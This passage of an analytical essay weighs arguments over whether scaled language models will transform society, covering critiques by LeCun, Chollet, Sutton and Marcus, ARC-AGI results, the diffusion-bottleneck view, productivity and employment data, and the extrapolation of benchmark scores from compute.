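*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank CFG, notes that by 2024 the leading models could handle images, audio and video as well as text. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that transcripts of YouTube would help much, because a lot of its 150 billion minutes of video is music, still pictures or game footage. But the images contain far more data than the transcripts. LeCun estimates that a person's eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, and at that rate YouTube would hold some 180,000 times as much data as all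 the public text. Developers are therefore short of text rather than data, but it is much less clear how much a model can learn from images, audio and video.

### Meaning from text alone

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people.

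The octopus can reply convincingly as long as the messages are small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that no amount of text is enough to learn this relation, because text contains only the words.

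This argument has done badly as a prediction of what models would be unable to say, because language models give sensible advice about bears. But the internet, unlike the cable, contains plenty of such advice, so good advice doesn't prove that a model knows what a bear is.

A better test is whether a network can work out something that never appears in its training data. Patel describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on the moves from games of Othello, written as codes such as "E3". They didn't give it the rules or any indication that there was a board. Yet they could reconstruct the position of the pieces from the network's internal state, so text alone had been enough for it to build a model of what the text was about. But Othello has a tiny board and exact rules, and Bender and Koller could reply that the network still did not understand what a piece was.

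The argument also applies less and less to the systems in use. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn meaning if its data included some connection to the world. Current models train on pictures, and many run programs and get the results back. When Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, 51% thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. For models that also had images or sensor data, the figure was 67%. Respondents used their own definitions of "understand", which may help explain why 61% of those in the United States but only 31% of those in Europe accepted the claim about text-only models.

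The mathematics results don't settle this dispute. No one can see or touch a prime number, so a system can reason about primes without the kind of grounding it would need to reason about bears.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

LeCun spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and then left to start AMI, which builds an alternative to language models. He often begins by comparing a model with a small child. The model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of text, which at three bytes each come to 60 to 90 terabytes, and he rounds this to 100. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that a person would need about 400,000 years to read the model's text. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

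The arithmetic is right, but it shows little. What the eyes see changes little from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes add nothing new. People blind from birth receive none of this data and grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

LeCun has also been wrong about what language models can learn from text. In January 2022 he said that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this and even "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move.

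The more important part of LeCun's case concerns planning. He argues that a system acts intelligently only if it can predict the results of its actions before it takes them. He calls the part that makes these predictions a world model. The system compares several possible sequences of actions, using the world model to predict where each would lead, and picks the one that gets closest to its goal.

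Learning a world model from video is difficult because most details are unpredictable. If someone stands a pen upright on their hand and lets go, it will certainly fall, but nobody can predict which way. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame wastes effort on such details, and LeCun says he spent about ten years failing with this approach. He now favours a method that first turns each scene into a more abstract description that omits whatever is unpredictable, then predicts the next description.

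According to LeCun, language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. He regards writing out intermediate steps as a very inefficient imitation of reasoning. In December 2025, he said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that more synthetic data, more human feedback and new kinds of reinforcement learning were "just never going to work" as a path to superintelligence. A few months later, while at Brown University to give a lecture, he dismissed the investment in language models as "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

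He makes an exception for mathematics and coding. By mid-2026 he had told Gamble that models work so well in those fields because reasoning there consists more or less of manipulating symbols. So he can accept the Riemann proof without changing his mind.

This exception may be more important than it looks, because it covers the field that matters most to the optimists. Research on AI consists largely of mathematics and code, and automating most of it would meet Cotra's lowered bar for transformative AI. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand the physical world, they could still help to invent the systems that do. He would presumably answer that choosing what to build takes more than manipulating symbols.

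Evidence for LeCun's alternative is still limited. In October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which, they say, a small model with the right data represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*). This counts against relying on size, but it doesn't establish that such a system can run a factory or a power grid, the sort of work AMI is aiming at. LeCun also has a stake in the outcome, having reportedly raised $1 billion for the company (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

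### Learning a new task quickly

In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet objected to the usual practice of measuring AI progress by skill at specific tasks. He argued that such skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough training data can bring a system to almost any level of skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His ARC-AGI tests therefore use puzzles that are new to the system and need almost no prior knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

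The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is also a fairly direct test of LeCun's claim about planning. It consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to find out what each action does by trying it. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need when they first play. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

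When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models could do hardly any of it. Scores then rose quickly, partly because of better models and partly because of the software around them, which testers call a harness. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It makes the model write the rules of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, correct it, and plan by running it.

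| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Keeps its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |

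Schema raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 82 points without changing any of the model's parameters. The gain is somewhat inflated, because anyone can study the public games, and the team replayed low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Still, the language model wrote a program that predicts what each action will do, which is a world model in LeCun's sense.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar two months later without Schema. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model reduced unfamiliar games to logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% by December.

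These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't predict the effects of their actions at all. LeCun could fairly point out that the games have discrete squares and exact rules, which makes them more like mathematics than like working in a kitchen. The results don't settle whether the same approach works with liquids, tools and other people, and most of the economy depends on dealing with those.

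AI systems can now solve most of Chollet's older puzzles too. ARC-AGI-2 shows a few examples of how one pattern of coloured squares turns into another and asks the system to apply the same change to a new pattern. The winning score in the 2025 competition was 24.03%. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. These systems had to run offline, so they couldn't use the largest commercial models. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test.

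None of this shows that a model learns as efficiently as a person by Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize counts actions within a game and leaves out the enormous amount of training beforehand. Astra's best run also cost about $19,000. But the prediction that people took from Chollet's work, that language models would fail at truly unfamiliar tasks, now looks weak. The narrower claim that scale wasn't enough still holds, since the same model could fail or nearly finish the test depending on the software around it.

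### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with Patel that language models start with the wrong kind of learning. They learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen and finds out whether it was right. In his view, a system without a goal in the world also has no standard for judging one action better than another. He therefore didn't accept that imitating text gives a model a useful head start on learning from experience.

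This view is awkward for believers in scaling, who often cite Sutton in their support. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In the interview, he suggested that language models might turn out to be another example of the methods that lose, because they depend so heavily on what people have written.

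The results of the past year go against his view of the head start. The models that solved famous problems in mathematics were first trained to imitate text, and without that training they would have produced almost no correct proofs to be rewarded for.

Sutton has a stronger case about what happens after training. Developers normally freeze a model's parameters before they release it. A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week will usually avoid it in the second, but a model will repeat the mistake unless its input includes something that prevents it. The sceptic in Patel's 2023 debate argued that a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a network needs many examples of an idea, in many contexts, to learn it.

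Developers have so far made up for some of this with better memory. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and a condensed version of long histories. With both on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the standard set-up.

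These notes let a model learn within a game, and being unable to do that used to look like a serious weakness. But a job lasts much longer than a game, and it's uncertain whether notes can replace the gradual changes in judgement that come from years of practice. If they can, Sutton's objection will matter much less than he thinks.

### Abstract rules and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks don't reliably learn abstract rules. In one of his early examples, a network was trained to copy binary numbers from its input to its output, using only even numbers. It failed on odd numbers because its training had never required a 1 in the last place. A person would have grasped the rule "copy the input" and applied it to any number. Large models used to show similar gaps. As Patel's sceptic complained in 2023, a model could name Tom Cruise's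 mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

Marcus's remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. Results on Chollet's puzzles give this some support. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without a neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either did alone. Both scores are far below Chen's later 91.25%.

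Two days after the Riemann proof came out, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't change his view. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. The system also depended on Lean, a symbolic program, and on Lean's library of over two million lines of mathematics, built by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a remarkable feat that led to little else.

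Marcus stressed that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge made up that number as a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still far too long for anyone to read. Marcus had also heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof. However, the announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions new ideas from the simpler problem that Alpöge used as a guide, and credits Claude with a crucial step that he says would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

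Alpöge did choose the direction, so Marcus is right that nobody just typed in the problem and waited. But other systems have needed much less help, including the one that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that people use for many other kinds of work.

Marcus's best point is that a model that is often wrong can still produce a correct proof if it tries enough times and Lean filters out the failures. Doctors and tax advisers have no comparable filter. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and that has clearly happened.

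He can also claim the proof as a success for hybrids, since it combined a neural network with a symbolic program. That is true, but it makes his position much less discouraging than it once sounded. Developers gave the network access to existing software and didn't have to redesign it around explicit rules. If language models can get what they lack from a tool, then the lack limits what scaling alone can achieve, but hardly limits systems that contain a language model.

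### What researchers expected

Most researchers were sceptical about scaling, at least until recently. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques, with the computation and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in language processing. This statement was demanding. Someone who expected language models to transform society should still have disagreed with it if they thought a few new training methods would be needed or one important problem would remain unsolved.

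Other answers suggest that the doubts were not just a result of the question's wording. More than 72% of respondents thought that the field put too much emphasis on scale. And 30% expected funding and jobs in language-processing research to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years (by 2032), though only 7% agreed without reservation.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a later survey in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. By then the phrase had become ambiguous. Developers had already begun to train models with reinforcement learning to reason at length, so one respondent might have counted this as a current approach and another as a new one. The result is good evidence that researchers doubted scaling alone, but not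 of what they thought about agents with tools, memory and a proof checker.

Both surveys also predate the main results in mathematics, which surprised amateur and professional forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann proof was in the 2040s in July and was still 2035 a week before the proof. Many of those forecasters don't update their numbers often, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026.

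## The case that institutions set the pace

A language model could have every ability that LeCun, Sutton and Marcus say is missing and still take decades to change how most people work. Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of a superintelligence that arrives suddenly and remakes society by itself.

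They offer the essay as a worldview and don't try to answer every objection. It describes what they consider the median outcome but gives no probabilities, and they say they don't know what will come after it.

### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, and adoption is a person or firm's decision to use it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the last stage, diffusion, as changes to working processes, organisations, laws and norms.

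Suppose a new model can assess mortgage applications. Somebody then has to build a product that connects it to a bank's records, and a bank has to buy it. At first the bank will probably have its staff check every decision, so the model will save little time. The large savings come only when the bank changes who approves loans and who is responsible for the bad ones, and when its regulator accepts the change.

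The stages move at different speeds because different things hold them up. A laboratory can demonstrate an ability that works most of the time, but a product has to work almost every time. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009 and didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. Michael makes a similar complaint about SuperGLUE.

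Adoption can also look wider than it is. According to the slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are old, but *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that even in mid-2026 most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

Reorganisation was the slowest stage for earlier technologies. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, as the IMF (2025) recounts. Industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise its overall productivity much.

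Electricity followed a similar course. Factories had been laid out around one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the building and the work. Rinehart (2026), drawing on the economic historian Paul David in testimony to the US Senate, dates the gains to after 1914–17, more than 30 years after Edison opened a power station in New York.

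The comparison with electric motors probably exaggerates how long AI will take to change the economy. People can start using a chatbot without installing a machine, and a language model can help a company reorganize by rewriting its software and drafting its new procedures, which a motor couldn't do. The history is still a good reason to doubt that a change in what models can do will quickly produce a similar change in the economy.

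### Why one slow step limits the whole

Suppose an architect spends 40 hours on each house, 20 of them drawing and 20 visiting the site and talking to the client. If AI makes the drawing instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, each house takes 20 hours and the architect can design twice as many. Output can't more than double, however good the AI gets at drawing. If the AI makes drawing four times as fast, each house takes 25 hours and output rises by 60%.

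In general, if AI does a share f of the hours k times as fast:

output multiplier = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Doubling the speed of 3.5% of working hours therefore raises output by less than 2%. But the gains grow very quickly as f, the share of hours affected, approaches 1. If AI makes 90% of the hours instantaneous, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. Automating the last few tasks adds far more output than automating the first few, so an AI that does all of a job could have a very different effect from one that does most of it.

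The same limit applies between organisations. If every architect designs twice as many houses but the planning office approves only as many as before, the number of houses built does not rise.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor et al. ask how to make trials faster, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. They think that people who assume a superintelligence will remove this obstacle, and people who treat it as permanent, stop analysing the problem too early. They have founded a research organisation to study such bottlenecks.

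A slow step also doesn't limit output as strictly as the architect's example suggests. Companies can run several trials at once if they have the money and the patients. They can also test better drugs. If AI raises the share of drugs that pass their trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many medicines, even if each trial takes as long as before.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor and colleagues, takes rapid progress more seriously. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace.

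### Output and productivity

The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated this effect with the Federal Reserve's economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. But about three quarters of that went on imports, which don't add to American output, so Furman estimates that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The stock market boom that came with it brings the total to about 0.6%.

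These numbers can't confirm the diffusion argument, because they leave out whatever firms gain from using AI. They would be just as small if AI were already transforming every office. Furman separately calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He also warns that his estimates come from a single model.

Others see a bigger effect. In February 2026, Ma reported a Stanford economist's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that firms were entering a "harvest phase" (*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The reasoning relies on a J-shaped curve, in which productivity stalls or dips before it rises. This happens because firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on reorganising, which produces little that statisticians can measure.

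The timing makes it hard to attribute 2025's productivity growth to generative AI. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts productivity growth at roughly 2.5%, but finds that it no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for the business cycle, for instance for how heavily firms were using their capacity.

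The official figures may miss some of the benefit because GDP, as RAND points out, largely leaves out what people gain from free services such as chatbots. This matters for measuring how much better off people are, but it could hardly hide a transformation of the kind Cotra defined, in which the economy grows by 30% a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect weak productivity figures in 2026, but the J-curve also predicts them in the early years, as does a forecast in which a few companies automate their own research before the rest of the economy changes. The figures rule out the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but they are poor evidence about the next five years. Carollo and colleagues themselves think large and lasting effects on productivity are likely.

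### The missing white-collar jobs

Employment figures show a larger change, although its cause is unclear. According to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) adds that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had never hired people for the missing jobs, rather than laying people off.

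In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. This is better evidence that AI is involved than the 1.5 million figure, because it compares industries that use AI a lot with the rest. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the overall labour market.

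AI can't easily explain the whole gap. The decline started in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when hardly any employer could have reorganised around it. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree.

If AI did cause much of the gap, the figures would be some evidence against the view that its effects will take decades. A firm can stop hiring junior staff without reorganising its work, so AI could harm young workers well before reorganisation brings gains. But even then the effect on output would be modest. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so doing the same work with 1.5 million fewer people would raise output per worker by about 1%.

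### Where science slows down

Science is especially important because, on Karnofsky's definition, AI would transform society by speeding up science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week lets someone do about 18% more.

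In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of the researchers asked said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. The researchers also reported a substantial demand for checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Hall also notes, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that AI helps less in the laboratory.

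A longer queue still has some use, because a laboratory that can test ten ideas a year is better off choosing them from 100 candidates than from 20, if it can tell which are promising. The survey also didn't measure discoveries. The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and most members of the team work for Google, which sells AI.

OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report a similar pattern in *Science at the Frontier*, based on half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for instance to have the answer checked or revised. Of those surveyed, 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so they were likely enthusiasts.

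### Whether AI can remove the slow parts

People who expect faster change can accept nearly all of this evidence. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He estimates that information technology makes up 1% of the economy, and that well-specified coding tasks are a small fraction of that.

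He replies that automated researchers will develop the missing abilities. He expects them to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. In the architect's example, the next model would also visit the site and talk to the client. A person would then have nothing left to do in the job, so the factor of two would no longer apply.

This conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, which Second Thoughts describes as a feedback loop between research and real use, so that slow adoption also slows invention. Patel has some evidence against their account. He paid for a study comparing public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better filtering and better methods for generating synthetic text, which machine-learning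 researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

However, the study covers only pretraining, and filtering can't recover knowledge that nobody wrote down. An AI company may still need to see its models fail in real hospitals and law firms before it knows what to fix. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is as easy to automate as Patel thinks. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. The team thinks the gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones is widening, and plans to repeat the test as models improve.

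Even an AI that could do every job would remove only some of the delays. It would speed up work that is slow because skilled people are scarce or busy. But it couldn't find out in a week whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, and it couldn't approve the drug unless a government let it. Governments can move quickly when they see enough reason to, as they did when Covid vaccines went from design to authorisation in less than a year in 2020. So these delays are partly a choice, which makes them harder to forecast than either side tends to suggest.

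### Why forecasters who expect great change still disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is 14 years away, at the short end of the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, but it is still cautious compared with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. In the debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate their research in 2027. He expected AI's current limitations, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

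Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems keep finding ways to use them better, until ten years of progress take perhaps six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

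Their dispute is therefore about a possible bottleneck inside AI research. If better ideas can't substitute for more chips and data for long, progress will depend on how fast companies can build data centres and collect data, even if no regulator or cautious employer slows it. Someone could agree with Kokotajlo about AI research and with Narayanan and Kapoor about the rest of the economy, and expect superintelligence in 2028 but ordinary growth for years afterwards.

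The two agreed on more than Patel had expected. Neither thought the gap between their probabilities was huge, and both thought a serious plan was needed even at the lower one.

Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. A robot that folds laundry in a demonstration would still be at the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, and someone would have to make it cheap and reliable before many households bought one.

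## Whether benchmark scores can be forecast from compute

Finnveden's 2020 forecast predicted how benchmark scores would rise with training compute. It was easier to check than a forecast of superintelligence, which can't be checked until its date arrives, because developers kept publishing scores for larger models. It used a scaling law to estimate the loss a developer could reach with a given amount of compute, then a fitted curve to convert that loss into a score. The scaling law has held up better than the fitted curve.

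### From compute to loss

By 2023 Finnveden had replaced OpenAI's scaling laws with the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, it gives:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 × N^(−0.34) + 410.7 × D^(−0.28)

No amount of training removes the 1.69. Finnveden now plotted test scores against the other two terms, which make up the reducible loss.

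Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The parameter and token terms of its loss are 0.08 and 0.16, so its reducible loss is about 0.25. With ten times the compute, a developer can increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of √10 (about 3.2). The terms then fall to 0.06 and 0.12, and the reducible loss to about 0.17. This cuts the reducible loss by nearly a third, although the total loss only falls from 1.94 to 1.86.

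According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used a power law fitted to smaller models to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a dataset drawn from the company's own code.

Predictions get worse, though, the further they extend beyond the compute of the training runs they are based on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found this when it fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times as much compute.

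Small models also show a clear trend only when researchers try many training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They found no usable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each size. The law became clear at 64 combinations and accurate at 256. They still warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate.

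Finnveden had a similar problem with the smaller versions of GPT-3, whose training settings probably didn't suit the amount of text they were trained on. He could convert the models' losses into compute in two ways, and the resulting estimates differed by a factor of about four for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. These differences are tolerable in a forecast that spans several orders of magnitude.

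### From loss to scores

Finnveden's crucial assumption was that models with the same loss get the same scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this by training more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. On 12 English and Chinese tests, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

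But all those models learned from the same collection of text and had the same basic design, and loss is much less informative for comparing models from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Arkil Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this with their rankings on six hard tests of science, mathematics, programming and professional knowledge. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking the models by how well they predicted the steps in strong solutions to the test problems raised it to 0.81.

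A larger model can give the correct answer a higher probability than a smaller model does and still choose a wrong one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong option 2%, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 10% and the same wrong option 12%, so it gets the question wrong. To forecast the larger model's score, a researcher would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

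In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the scoring method affects the correlation between benchmark results and training compute. One of their tests was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. For about 90% of its questions, the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When that probability was measured relative to the other answer options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

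### Finnveden's forecast after PaLM and GPT-4

Google's PaLM, released in 2022, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the earlier graph without refitting the curves, and their average fell right on the trend.

The individual results were less tidy. Finnveden repeated the exercise in 2023 with PaLM-2 and GPT-4, and the table includes the GPT-4 results.

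| Test or category | Model | Score compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | PaLM | Above |
| Common sense, reading | PaLM | On trend |
| Sentence completion, Winograd pronoun questions, factual questions | PaLM | Below |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | GPT-4 | Above |
| HellaSwag (what happens next in an everyday scene) | GPT-4 | On trend |
| WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading with arithmetic) | GPT-4 | Below |

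PaLM-2 showed much the same pattern as PaLM, but it was a poor test. Its size and training data were known only from a press leak, and Google had published its scores with one solved example in the prompt instead of several. Plausible estimates of its effective compute ranged from about 4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Finnveden couldn't tell from the graph which end of that range was right.

GPT-4's average was also on trend, assuming it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as Epoch estimates, or over 60 times GPT-3's compute. But Finnveden had by then refitted the curves to include PaLM, so GPT-4 tested them at only about eight times the compute of the largest model he had used, while his forecast covered five or six orders of magnitude. OpenAI had also reported results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original graph. Those four didn't include SuperGLUE, and models had nearly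 solved all of them.

Finnveden was cautious about these successes. He called PaLM's average "amusingly right-on-trend" and noted that the tests were weighted arbitrarily. He had also expected better algorithms to put newer models ahead of curves fitted to older ones, so a score that only matched the curve was slightly disappointing. And because Google hadn't published PaLM's loss, he had to infer it from the model's size and data. An error in that step could have cancelled an error in the next step.

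Still, this is a respectable record for curves fitted to so few models. *Predictions for GPT-N* used the same GPT-3 results and judged most of the trends by eye, one test at a time. It predicted that about half of the skills, including HellaSwag, would improve little with larger models. But GPT-4's HellaSwag score matched the increase that Finnveden's curve had predicted.

### Tests with more models

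David Owen tried the method on a larger set of models in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 families on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. He then hid the larger models' scores and predicted them from the rest. His predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude of compute ahead were off by six percentage points on average.

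How much a six-point error matters depends on where the model is on the curve. If a score is rising by 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the error equals misjudging the compute by a factor of 2.5. Near the top, where a tenfold increase might add only three points, it equals a factor of 100. It is therefore much easier to predict next year's score than to predict when models will nearly solve a test. From his 2023 graph, Finnveden estimated that 90% was about one order of magnitude away and 95% about three.

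Owen's predictions for single tasks varied more in accuracy. More than half were within 10%, but some were very inaccurate, particularly on multiple-choice tasks, as would be expected from Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

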